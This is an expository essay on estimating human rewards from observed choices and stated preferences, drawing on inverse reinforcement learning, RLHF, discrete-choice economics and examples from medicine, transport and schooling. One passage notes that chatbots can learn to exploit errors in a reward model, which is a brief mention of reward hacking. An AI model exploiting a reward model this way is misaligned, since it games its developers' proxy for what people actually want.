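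Researchers have also tried to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) used demonstrations from many similar tasks but found the planner difficult to learn without prior knowledge of the biases, according to the summary in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022).

### How much error a wrong model causes

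Assuming the wrong amount of randomness σ only rescales the estimated rewards, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate prove that for softmax choice, this is the only error in the model that always preserves the whole ranking. Under the older assumption that people always choose the best action, no error is guaranteed to preserve it.

Errors in the discount factor are much more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies alike, to 1. They prove that if the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the true one, inverse reinforcement learning cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. The same is true of the transition probabilities.

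Suppose someone is offered a payment today in return for a charge of 100 every day from tomorrow, forever. If their discount factor β is 0.91, the charges have a present cost of 100 × 0.91 / 0.09 = 1,011, so they refuse a payment of 950. An analyst who assumes that β is 0.90 calculates a cost of 900 and expects them to accept. To explain the refusal, the analyst has to conclude that the person dislikes something else about the deal, and that this dislike is equivalent to a cost of more than 50. If every amount were a thousand times larger, this nonexistent dislike would exceed 50,000.

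The error is large because big rewards nearly cancel over time. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out such rewards might restore a guarantee, but the analyst would have to be sure of not ruling out the true reward.

They also show that small errors in the observed choice frequencies can reverse the estimated ranking. With σ at 1, a person chooses an action 50.5% of the time if it is better than its alternative by 0.02, and 49.5% of the time if it is worse by 0.02. A sampling error of one percentage point would reverse the estimated preference. I don't find this example very worrying, because the wrong choice is only 0.02 worse by the person's own reward. It counts as a complete reversal because their measure doesn't take the size of the stakes into account.

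Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they start with an equally bad result. When actions lie on a continuous scale, such as the angle of a steering wheel, they can take any set of records and construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the analyst assumes, but whose reward the analyst gets badly wrong. This person departs from the assumed behaviour only at the precise actions in the records. A real driver is unlikely to favour an angle of 12.30 degrees without also favouring 12.31.

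For less contrived cases, they prove that

average squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × D

where D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the assumed choice probabilities are from the true ones. The number c measures how sharply the fit gets worse as the parameters move away from their best values. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is about 0.2 or less. Halving that limit requires a model four times as accurate by this measure.

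The result requires a unique best-fitting reward and a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this condition means that if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails, although it seems natural for choices between ice cream flavors, where nobody switches to vanilla because chocolate has become better.

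The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If someone has false beliefs about transition probabilities, D is at most 2kR/(1 − β)² times the largest error in those beliefs, where k is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. With two actions, rewards of up to 1 and β at 0.99, the bound is 40,000 times the largest error.

Their experiments are therefore better evidence than this formula. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an analyst who assumed nearly perfect play would be wrong about where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players, their estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. They got similar results with simulated people who were short-sighted or underestimated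 the chance of slipping off course. However, each task had only one unknown number in its reward, which makes estimation much easier than usual.

Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, and that rewards with similar parameters can still rank policies very differently. Both papers can be right. Rust's model of Harold Zurcher had two unknown numbers and a fixed cost of replacement, so it is closer to the cases that Hong and colleagues studied. Skalse and Abate's objection applies more to flexible rewards that have a separate number for every state and action.

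### False beliefs

The doctor who withholds the stroke drug may underestimate how many strokes it prevents. An analyst who already knew her reward could infer this from her choices.

In professional tennis, a server wants to win and can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. In game theory, a server who mixes directions in equilibrium must have the same chance of winning with each, because otherwise he would use the better one more often. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) tested and rejected a version of this prediction, that every serving strategy gives the same chance of winning the service game. It then used dynamic programming to find each server's best strategy. For most elite servers, this strategy gave a significantly higher chance of winning than the one they used. The players studied included Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak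 Djokovic, according to GCER's *Fall 2022 Featured Research Profile* (2022), a summary from the university where three of the four researchers worked.

If these players want only to win, they must be wrong about which serves work. In an invented example, a server aims left 73% of the time and right 27%, but wins 62% of the points when he aims left and 65% when he aims right. Under the softmax rule, he believes that serving left raises his chance of winning the point by σ × ln(73/27), or about σ. If σ is 0.1, he thinks left is 10 percentage points better, when it is actually 3 percentage points worse. The analyst can't set σ to 1 here, because the known reward already fixes the unit. But whatever σ is, the server's choices imply that he thinks left is better.

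The evidence from tennis is mixed. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play*, examined nearly half a million serves from about 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to the equilibrium prediction and women's somewhat less close. Receivers would also adapt if a server changed his habits, which could reduce the gains that Anderson and colleagues calculated. A player may also enjoy winning with a spectacular serve more than with a dull one, and an analyst who treated winning as the whole reward would mistake this enjoyment for a false belief.

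Outside sport, the analyst usually knows neither an agent's reward nor its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) therefore treats the agent's model of the world as partly unknown too, and works out which actions the agent might take in new conditions.

### Limited attention and planning

Someone with accurate general knowledge may not look up the details. Suppose a shopper picks at random between two identical bags of rice that differ in price by 5 cents. An analyst using the softmax rule would conclude that she doesn't care about money. But she may care about money and think checking the labels isn't worth 5 cents. If the difference rose to $5, she would check, and the analyst's prediction would be wrong.

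Economists call this rational inattention. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes how an analyst can use people's actions to estimate both their utility and their cost of gathering information. To do this for the shopper, the analyst would need to see her choices at several price differences.

In robotics, *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intention by modelling a planner with limited ability to choose the steps of a task and carry out the movements. It represents candidate intentions as short programs, so they can include an order of steps as well as a final goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also drops the assumption of perfect behaviour, but works with a set of feasible rewards instead of a single estimate. The first two approaches allow more realistic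 planners than softmax does, but researchers still have to choose what kind of planner to allow.

### Impulse and considered preference

A person may also have two conflicting rewards. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), model a social media user with two minds, one that acts on impulse and one that considers long-term benefits. The platform's data show only how much the person uses it. Even a company trying to make its users happy could therefore fail if it treats use as a sign of benefit.

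As a simplified example, suppose a user gets news from friends worth 10 on each visit to an app, and each minute there takes away 0.3 in value from other things she could be doing. She decides deliberately whether to visit, but once there she scrolls on impulse.

| Minutes per visit | Benefit of a visit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 7 |
| 20 | 4 |
| 30 | 1 |
| 40 | −2 |

As the app becomes harder to put down, her minutes rise and each visit does her less good. When a visit would take 40 minutes, she deletes the app. In Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, changes to a platform can likewise raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit. An analyst who used minutes to estimate her reward would have seen it rise until she deleted the app. Other changes, such as more news from close friends, could raise both her minutes and her benefit, so the analyst can't assume that more minutes mean less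 benefit either.

Here the analyst could do better by learning from her decision to open the app and ignoring how long she stays. This assumes that opening the app is the considered choice, which is plausible for someone who visits once a day but much less so for someone who reaches for her phone every few minutes.

### Information that only the chooser has

The softmax model already allows for private information through its shocks. But it assumes that the shocks are independent across actions and periods, and a doctor's private information often isn't.

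Suppose a doctor can see how much pain each patient is in, but the hospital doesn't record it. In units of σ, prescribing a painkiller is worth 2 to her if the pain is severe and −2 if it is mild, because of the side effects. She therefore prescribes it to 88% of patients in severe pain and 12% of those in mild pain. If 80% of her patients are in severe pain, she prescribes it to 73% overall. An analyst using the hospital's records would calculate ln(73/27), or about 1, and conclude that prescribing the painkiller is worth that much to her for every patient.

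A program that maximised this estimated reward would give the drug to everyone, including the patients for whom she thinks it does more harm than good. The estimate also predicts that she will still prescribe the drug to 73% of patients at a clinic where only 20% are in severe pain, but she would prescribe it to 27%.

If each patient's pain stays the same between visits, 86% of those who got the drug at the first visit get it again at the second, compared with 39% of those who didn't. The analyst might also conclude that the doctor likes to keep patients on a drug once they have started, when she is only responding to the same pain at both visits.

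The analyst could know exactly how well the painkiller works and still misjudge what the doctor wants. This problem differs from the confounding that distorts estimates of a drug's effect, although the same missing variable can cause both.

### People with different tastes

An analyst who combines many people's choices can end up with a reward that describes none of those people. Suppose half of a town's commuters prefer the train to the bus by 3σ, and the other half prefer the bus by 3σ. Half of all trips are then by train, so an analyst who assumes that everyone has the same reward will conclude that every commuter is indifferent.

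Now the bus company cuts its fare, which makes the bus 1 unit more attractive to everyone. Indifferent people would respond strongly, but few actual commuters are close to indifferent.

| | Bus share before | Bus share after |
|---|---|---|
| Commuters who prefer the train | 5% | 12% |
| Commuters who prefer the bus | 95% | 98% |
| True average | 50% | 55% |
| Prediction assuming one taste | 50% | 73% |

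A mixture model allows for several types of people, each with its own reward function. If w_k is the share of type k and π_k is that type's policy, the likelihood of one person's records is

Σ w_k Π π_k(aₜ|sₜ)

where the product runs over that person's choices and the sum over the types. The analyst estimates the shares and the rewards together, often by alternating between two steps. One works out how likely each person is to belong to each type, and the other re-estimates each type's reward using those probabilities as weights.

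The method depends on observing the same people more than once. With one trip per person, a town of indifferent commuters and a town of two opposed groups both produce an even split. Over ten trips, about 92% of commuters in the divided town would use the same form of transport at least nine times, compared with 2% in the indifferent town. The analyst could then identify both groups and predict the small response to the fare cut.

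If the pain of the doctor's patients is lasting, the same approach can help by treating severe and mild pain as two hidden types. This would remove the false impression that the doctor likes to keep people on the drug. But the analyst has to choose how many types to allow, and the model doesn't identify what makes them different. The two groups of commuters may have different tastes, or one group may live next to the station. If the difference is where they live, a commuter who moved house would start to behave like the other type.

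## Estimating the reward from stated preferences

An analyst who can't tell whether some commuters like trains or just live next to the station could ask whether they would still take the train if the alternative were equally close. The commuters may never have faced that choice, so records of their trips may not include it. Asking lets the analyst choose the comparisons and include options that don't exist yet. This matters especially in medicine because, as *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* points out, observed choices cover only the tests and treatments that regulators and insurers let patients get.

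The drawback is that people who answer a question don't have to live with the answer.

### Rewards from paired comparisons

The simplest question is whether someone prefers A or B. The usual model of the answer, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952, is the softmax rule with two options:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The likelihood of a set of answers is the product of these probabilities, one for each comparison:

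L(r) = Π exp(r_chosen) / (exp(r_chosen) + exp(r_rejected))

The analyst looks for the rewards that maximise the likelihood of people's stated choices under a logit model. If 75% of people choose A over B, the odds are 3 to 1, so r_A − r_B = ln 3, or about 1.1. If 75% also choose B over C, A's reward is about 2.2 higher than C's, and the model predicts that 90% will choose A over C. The analyst can test this prediction by asking people to choose between A and C.

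Questions like these can sometimes distinguish between rewards that fit the observed choices equally well. In the example of the two towns, half the people in A set out for B each day, which fitted both a reward of −1 for the trip and a reward of 8. Suppose the analyst asks them to compare a day of travelling with a day at home, ignoring whatever comes afterwards. If the true reward is −1, 27% will prefer travelling, and if it is 8, nearly everyone will. But respondents may find it hard to ignore what happens after the trip. If they take it into account, half will choose the trip, as they do in real life, and the analyst will learn nothing new.

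### Reward models

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to train programs on much more complex tasks than earlier work of this kind had. A person watched two clips of a program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network assigned a reward to each moment, and the clips' total rewards replaced r_A and r_B in the formula. Meanwhile, the program trained to increase the predicted reward, which produced new clips for people to compare.

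The researchers assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the comparison is obvious. If 75% choose A, this assumption raises the estimated reward difference from 1.1 to 1.25, since some of the votes for B are mistakes.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the real reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. It did less well on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 comparisons, and never got past the first level of Q*bert. It also trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour.

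In the racing game Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the program did better than one trained on the actual score. People were partly judging what a clip was likely to lead to, so the network learned a mixture of reward and value. This speeds up training, but such a mixture can give wrong predictions when the environment changes.

The timing of the questions mattered too. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The network had learned only part of the reward from the early clips.

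Chatbot developers use the same formula in reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they typically ask people which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and fit a reward model r(x,y), which scores answer y to prompt x. They then train the chatbot to earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour, because a chatbot can learn to exploit errors in the reward model. Other developers skip the reward model and adjust the chatbot's policy π directly. They use σ ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) as the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, where π₀ is the policy before this training. Both methods produce only an estimate, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the reward an AI system optimises as a proxy for a true one that is too complex to write down exactly.

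### Discrete-choice experiments

Researchers in health and transport usually want to know how much each feature of an option matters. In a discrete-choice experiment, they describe each option by a few attributes, such as price and travel time, and vary their levels. *The effect of out-of-pocket costs and financial rewards*, a study of lifestyle programmes, explains that respondents complete a series of tasks, choosing one of at least two options in each.

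Suppose the reward for a train journey is −a for each minute and −b for each dollar. When two trains cost the same and one is 10 minutes faster, 73% of respondents choose the faster one, so 10a = ln(73/27), or about 1. When the faster train costs $2 more, respondents split evenly, so 10a = 2b. This gives a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, and an hour saved is worth 60 × 0.1 / 0.5 = $12.

Health researchers calculate prices for medical features in the same way. *A choice experiment assessment of stated early response to COVID-19 vaccines* cites a Dutch survey of 536 people about a vaccine for a hypothetical pandemic. Respondents were willing to pay between €6 and €39 for a 10% increase in effectiveness, depending on how severe the disease was.

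But none of the train passengers had to pay. If they cared less about price because the money was imaginary, b is too low. If b should be 1, an hour is worth only $6. Economists call this error hypothetical bias. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) collects several definitions of it, most of which compare what people say they would pay with what they pay when the money is real.

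Estimates of the size of hypothetical bias vary. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019) combined 77 studies of consumer goods and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. The gap was larger for expensive products. It was also larger for indirect methods, such as discrete-choice experiments, which infer what people would pay from their choices, than for asking them directly. Marketing researchers had generally assumed the opposite. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* used 462 observations from 87 economic valuation studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of two. It also warns that outliers are common in such data and that some researchers have removed them arbitrarily, so a single correction factor for every survey would be hard to defend.

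Researchers try to reduce the bias by warning respondents about it, a method called cheap talk, or by counting only the answers that respondents are sure of.

A survey can exaggerate the prices people would pay and still predict fairly well who will accept a treatment. *Location, location, location*, a British study of COVID-19 vaccination, cites earlier work in which choice experiments accurately predicted choices about medical treatment and vaccination. But Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences* that there was still little evidence about how well these experiments predict real behaviour. This caveat remains standard, and *Influenza Vaccination Preferences Among Adults Aged 60 Years and Older in Beijing*, from 2026, lists it first among its limitations.

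### Adding up people who disagree

Even honest answers are hard to combine. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B by 1 and 40 prefer B to A by 3, and everyone answers without error. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward puts A above B by ln(60/40), or about 0.4. But in total the first group would gain 60 from A and the second would lose 120, so the summed reward favours B. (The sum assumes that one unit means the same for everybody, which comparisons can't show.)

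Errors in people's answers would help a little here, because people with weak preferences answer less consistently. If everyone followed the softmax rule, only 46% of answers would favour A. But the effect soon levels off. If the 40 people preferred B by 300 instead of 3, A's share would fall by only another 2 percentage points.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the fitted reward represents in such cases. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is answering or which instructions they had. They prove that if people compare every pair of options equally often, the fitted reward ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

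Now add a third option, C. The 60 people rank the options A, B, C, and the 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Option | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

A beats B and C head to head, but the fitted reward puts B first because everyone prefers B to C. Without C in the survey, A would come first. The analyst can therefore decide the result by choosing which options to compare. The 60 people could also restore A to first place by pretending to prefer C to B, which would cut B's count to 40%.

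The researchers give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns to score that information poorly, even though it only mildly annoys most users and may determine whether a poorer student can afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average reward from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. The 60–40 split between A and B would look the same if the 40 people preferred B by 0.1 instead of 3. The fitted ranking does match the average reward if hidden context only adds noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every option. Respondents' tiredness might meet this condition, but differences in wealth between students don't.

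As a partial repair, they propose estimating a range of rewards for each option. In one version the model gives each option a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing A over B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large s is a sign that hidden context matters for that option.

They tested this on a public dataset in which people had judged half the pairs of chatbot answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward models weren't given the standard used for each pair. The researchers then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers and checked how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25.1% of the time. Another version of their method gives each answer a probability for each of several reward levels. It scored the harmful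 answer higher 32.1% of the time when they ranked answers in the usual way, but only 13.4% when they ranked them by the bottom 1% of each answer's reward distribution. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, versus 68.2% for the ordinary model.

This is a good way to detect disagreement, but the researchers only scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot on the result. Ranking by the bottom of the range gives the most weight to whoever objects most. That makes sense for dangerous instructions, but on matters of taste it would let a small group with strong dislikes decide for everyone. If the analyst knows which group each person belongs to, it seems better to estimate a reward for each group and then choose the weights openly.

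### A written reward as evidence

People sometimes state their preferences by writing down a whole reward function. The pump owner's penalty of 10 for a breakdown is good evidence of what she thinks about call-out fees, but not of what she thinks about patients if she set it before the pump served a hospital.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this idea into a method. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment she has in mind. Let w be the true weights on a set of features, w̃ the weights she wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals that a robot maximising w̃ would produce in that environment. The probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to exp(κ w·φ̃), where κ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives

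P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(κ w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where P(w) is the prior probability of w, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written.

Their example is a robot that encounters lava, although its designer expected only grass, dirt and a target. The environment she had in mind contained no lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero whatever reward she wrote. The true weight on lava therefore has no effect on either the exponential or Z(w), and her stated reward gives the robot no information about that weight. If she gave lava a weight of 0, the robot should not conclude that lava is harmless.

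A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava may still enter it. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a path across one square of lava saves 4 steps, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10. The average weight is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward will take the short cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights, under which it loses 10 by crossing the lava and only 4 by taking the detour. In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often, even when they had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. The method did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

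A robot that plans like this will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The researchers expected it would need to ask its designer further questions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this approach by having the designer compare candidate reward functions. The original experiments used simulated designers with a simple pattern of errors. Real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly, which this model doesn't allow for.

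### Preferences from discharge summaries

Comparisons from doctors are expensive, so *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* derives them from text doctors have already written. A large language model read the discharge summaries of sepsis patients at a Boston hospital and scored each patient's course from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant survival with a good recovery, 3 meant survival with severe lasting problems, 2 meant death after a long decline, and 1 meant an abrupt and possibly avoidable death. The model also rated how much each summary revealed about sepsis treatment.

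The researchers paired patients with different scores and treated the higher score as preferred. They fitted a reward to the recorded states and doses with a version of the Bradley-Terry model, giving more weight to pairs with larger score differences and more informative summaries. The final cohort contained 25,370 intensive care stays.

To check the language model's scores, three clinicians independently scored 150 of the summaries using the same five definitions. The model gave the same score as a clinician 72% of the time, about as often as two clinicians agreed with each other (74%). This shows that the model applies the scale much as doctors do, but the scale still reflects its designers' judgments, such as that an abrupt death is worse than a slow one, and patients may not share them.

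The researchers trained a treatment policy on this reward and measured how far the doctors' doses were from the policy's recommendations. They then looked at how outcomes changed as that distance grew, after adjusting for age and several measures of illness. The table shows the change in outcomes for each standard deviation of distance from a policy.

| Policy | Days without organ support, out of the first 7 | Hours until shock ended |
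|---|---|---|
| Trained on clinical narratives | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Trained on survival only | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| Random doses | +0.21 | −4.2 |

Patients whose treatment was closer to the narrative policy recovered faster, and this link was stronger than for the survival policy. The link with deaths was about the same for both policies. The policies ranked in the same order in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam, although the differences between them were mostly smaller.

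The researchers describe these results as associations, and the last row supports that caution. Shock ended 4.2 hours sooner in patients whose treatment was further from a policy that picks doses at random, even though that policy uses no information about sepsis. A likely reason is that a dose of zero is further, on average, from a random dose than a medium dose is, so the patients furthest from the random policy were mostly those who needed little treatment. Confounding by severity may also explain part of the narrative policy's advantage, because patients far from its recommendations received more drugs and the adjustments may not have fully accounted for how sick they were.

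### Combining stated and observed choices

Surveys and records have different weaknesses, so researchers often use both. *Time preferences and COVID-19 vaccination uptake* compares people's vaccination status with their answers to twelve hypothetical choices about a future pandemic. Vaccination status may reflect a government mandate instead of a preference, and the hypothetical answers may not match what people would do. If both measures lead to the same conclusion, neither problem alone is likely to explain it.

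In reinforcement learning, Ibarz and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons. According to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), they first trained a program on human demonstrations and then added the demonstrations to the comparisons, assuming that the human's behaviour was always better than the program's. That assumption is reasonable early in training but becomes wrong if the program outperforms the human.

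Transport researchers can also estimate one reward function from survey answers and recorded choices together. Suppose a railway has records of only one kind of choice, where the faster train saves 10 minutes and costs $2 more, and 27% of passengers take it. This gives 10a − 2b = −1, which isn't enough to find both a and b. The survey question about two trains at the same price gave 10a = 1. Hypothetical bias about prices should matter less for that question because the prices didn't differ. The two equations give b = 1, so an hour saved is worth $6, compared with $12 from the survey alone.

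This calculation assumes that survey answers and real choices are equally noisy. If people answer more consistently in a survey, where no train is late or full, all the survey's weights will be too large by some factor λ. With λ = 2, the true value of 10a is 0.5, b is 0.75, and an hour is worth $4. The likelihood for the combined data therefore uses the reward r for real choices and λr for survey answers, and the analyst estimates λ along with the weights. To estimate λ, the analyst needs other attributes, such as the number of changes, that vary in both the survey and the records, and must assume that people trade these off the same way in both.

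## Testing an estimated reward and acting on it

The railway's estimate of what passengers would pay to save an hour was $4, $6 or $12, depending on what the analyst assumed about survey answers. Suppose the railway is planning an express that saves passengers 30 minutes and costs them $5 more. At $12 an hour, the time saved is worth $6, so a typical passenger would pay. At $6 or $4 an hour, it is worth $3 or $2, so a typical passenger would not. The decision to run the express therefore depends on the analyst's assumption, and the analyst should find this out before the railway buys the trains.

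### Refitting under other assumptions

The easiest test is to change an assumption and see whether the prediction changes, as in the earlier example of the unreliable trip between the two towns. An analyst can change the anchor action, the discount factor or the outcome weights. The estimated reward fails the test if another assumption that a well-informed person could accept would change the prediction or the recommended action.

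The bus company replaces old engines in 10% of months, and a nearly new engine next month is worth 5 more to it than an old one. An analyst can fit the company's replacement records perfectly with any discount factor β by adjusting the estimated reward for keeping an engine. The table shows what three such fits imply about two new situations. In one, the company gets a grant worth 1 for replacing an engine this month only. In the other, it will scrap the bus next month.

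| β | Immediate advantage of keeping the engine | Replacement rate with the grant | Replacement rate before scrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 23% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 4.7 | 23% | 0.9% |
| 0.9 | 6.7 | 23% | 0.1% |

The company can rely on the first prediction without knowing β. The second varies a hundredfold with β, so the analyst needs outside evidence about β before making it.

For outcome weights, the analyst can look for a threshold, as with hospital policies A and B. The stroke drug prevented 30 strokes and caused 20 serious bleeds per 1,000 patients, so it is worth giving if a bleed counts for less than 1.5 strokes. If the evidence is consistent with preventing 20 to 40 strokes, the threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 2 strokes. The patients counted a bleed as half a stroke, so by their weights the drug is worth giving across that whole range. Zhao recommends reporting the conditions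 under which a policy remains acceptable. When people can't agree on weights, Zhao prefers a Pareto frontier, which lists the policies that can't be improved on one outcome without worsening another.

Refitting can't reveal an error that every version shares, such as a wrong softmax rule.

### Predicting an environment left out of the fit

Researchers often try several versions of a model and keep the one that fits best, so a good fit to the recorded choices is weak evidence that the estimated reward is correct. A harder test is to estimate the reward without the data from one environment and then predict what people did there.

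Todd and Wolpin did this with a Mexican school subsidy in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003). A later version, *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2006, but the figures here come from the 2003 paper.

Mexico began the programme, PROGRESA, in 1997. It paid poor rural families whose children attended at least 85% of school days. The monthly payment rose from 70 pesos in third grade to 255 for girls and 225 for boys in ninth grade. Together with some other aid, the payments came to about a quarter of an average family's income. To measure the effect, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to the programme and 186 to a control group.

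Todd and Wolpin estimated their model using data from the control villages, and from the programme villages before the payments began. None of these families had received a subsidy, and school was free, so the data contained no variation in the price of school. But the children could work, and their wages varied.

A one-year version of the model shows why that is enough. A family's reward is its consumption, plus α + ε if the child attends school, where α is the average value of schooling to parents and ε is a random shock. A child who works adds a wage w to consumption, so the parents choose school if

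α + ε > w

With a subsidy b, they choose school if α + ε > w − b. The subsidy has the same effect as a fall in the child's wage. Suppose half the children attend school in places where they could earn 6,000 pesos a year, and 69% attend where they could earn 4,000. The model then predicts that a subsidy of 2,000 pesos would raise attendance in the first places from 50% to 69%. (These figures are invented.)

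This requires a peso of subsidy to matter as much to parents as a peso of the child's wages. It also requires a variable that affects wages without affecting how much parents value schooling. Todd and Wolpin used the distance to the nearest city, which may not meet this condition, since parents in remote villages may see less use for schooling.

In the full model, a couple decides each year whether to have another child, and whether each child aged 6 to 15 goes to school, stays at home or, from the age of 12, works. The parents look ahead until the wife is 59. The model has three hidden types of family, which differ in tastes and earnings. There were too many possible family histories to solve the Bellman equation for each one, so Todd and Wolpin solved it for 2,500 of them and interpolated the rest.

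They then added the subsidy to the family budget and predicted school attendance in the programme villages. The table covers children aged 12 to 15, and only the last row was left out of the fit.

| Villages | Girls, actual | Girls, predicted | Boys, actual | Boys, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, 1998 | 66.5% | 61.8% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Programme, 1997, before payments | 62.9% | 61.8% | 69.5% | 68.0% |
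| Programme, 1998, with payments | 74.4% | 74.9% | 76.3% | 77.1% |

The predictions in the last row are within 1 percentage point of the truth, but the predicted effects of the subsidy were less accurate. In the next table, the experimental figures come from comparing the subsidized villages with the control villages, with the same villages a year earlier, and with both together. The predicted figures are for three groups that received no payments, and equal each group's predicted attendance with a subsidy minus its actual attendance.

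| Children | Effect in the experiment, in points | Predicted effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Girls, 12–15 | 7.9 to 11.5 | 6.4 to 10.1 |
| Boys, 12–15 | 3.1 to 6.8 | 7.7 to 10.8 |
| Girls, 12–15, behind in school | 12.7 to 14.5 | 8.2 to 10.7 |
| Boys, 12–15, behind in school | 4.0 to 7.4 | 10.6 to 11.8 |

The prediction was good for girls overall, too low for girls who were behind, and too high for boys. Even the result for girls makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it was, because two errors nearly cancelled in the programme villages. The model put attendance in the 1998 control villages about 4 or 5 points too low. It also overestimated the effect of the subsidy, predicting attendance 11 to 12 points higher with it than without it for both sexes.

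However, the experiment's estimates for these families were imprecise. Todd and Wolpin used only landless households, which left 223 girls and 262 boys aged 12 to 15 in the programme villages in 1998. For boys, the comparison with the control villages has a margin of error of at least 8 points, so the true effect could still be 10 points. Among all households, including those with land, the effect on boys was larger and similar to the effect on girls.

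I would call this a moderate success. A model that assumed no response to money would have missed the effect on girls by about 10 points. But the sample was too small to reject many rival models, and the forecast wasn't blind, because Todd had already co-written an evaluation of the programme.

Todd and Wolpin describe two earlier tests of this kind. Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise (1992) used data from before 1982 to forecast how many workers would leave a firm when it offered them a bonus to retire. A model that assumed workers were forward-looking forecast this better than a purely statistical model. Keane and Wolpin (1997) forecast young men's later occupations. Their model of forward-looking men was more accurate than a statistical model for white-collar jobs but less accurate for blue-collar jobs, and a version in which the men ignored the future gave forecasts that were not credible. Such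 tests can therefore provide evidence about the discount factor, which choices in a single environment often can't.

### Using the schooling model to compare subsidies

The experiment could measure only the effect of the subsidy that Mexico paid. Todd and Wolpin used the estimated reward to simulate the effects of other subsidies, assuming that each had been available throughout the parents' marriage.

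| Policy | Extra years of school, girls | Extra years, boys | Cost per family, in pesos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original subsidy | 0.54 | 0.54 | 26,096 |
| Grades 6–9 only, payments 43% higher | 0.68 | 0.65 | 25,193 |
| 30,000 pesos for finishing ninth grade | 0.21 | 0.16 | 36,996 |
| 5,000 pesos a year with no conditions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 237,000 |

Moving the money to the later grades looks better because nearly all children attend the early grades anyway. But in the simulation, payments for younger children also help a poor family keep an older one in school, so cutting them without raising the later payments would lose about 30% of the gain for girls and 33% for boys.

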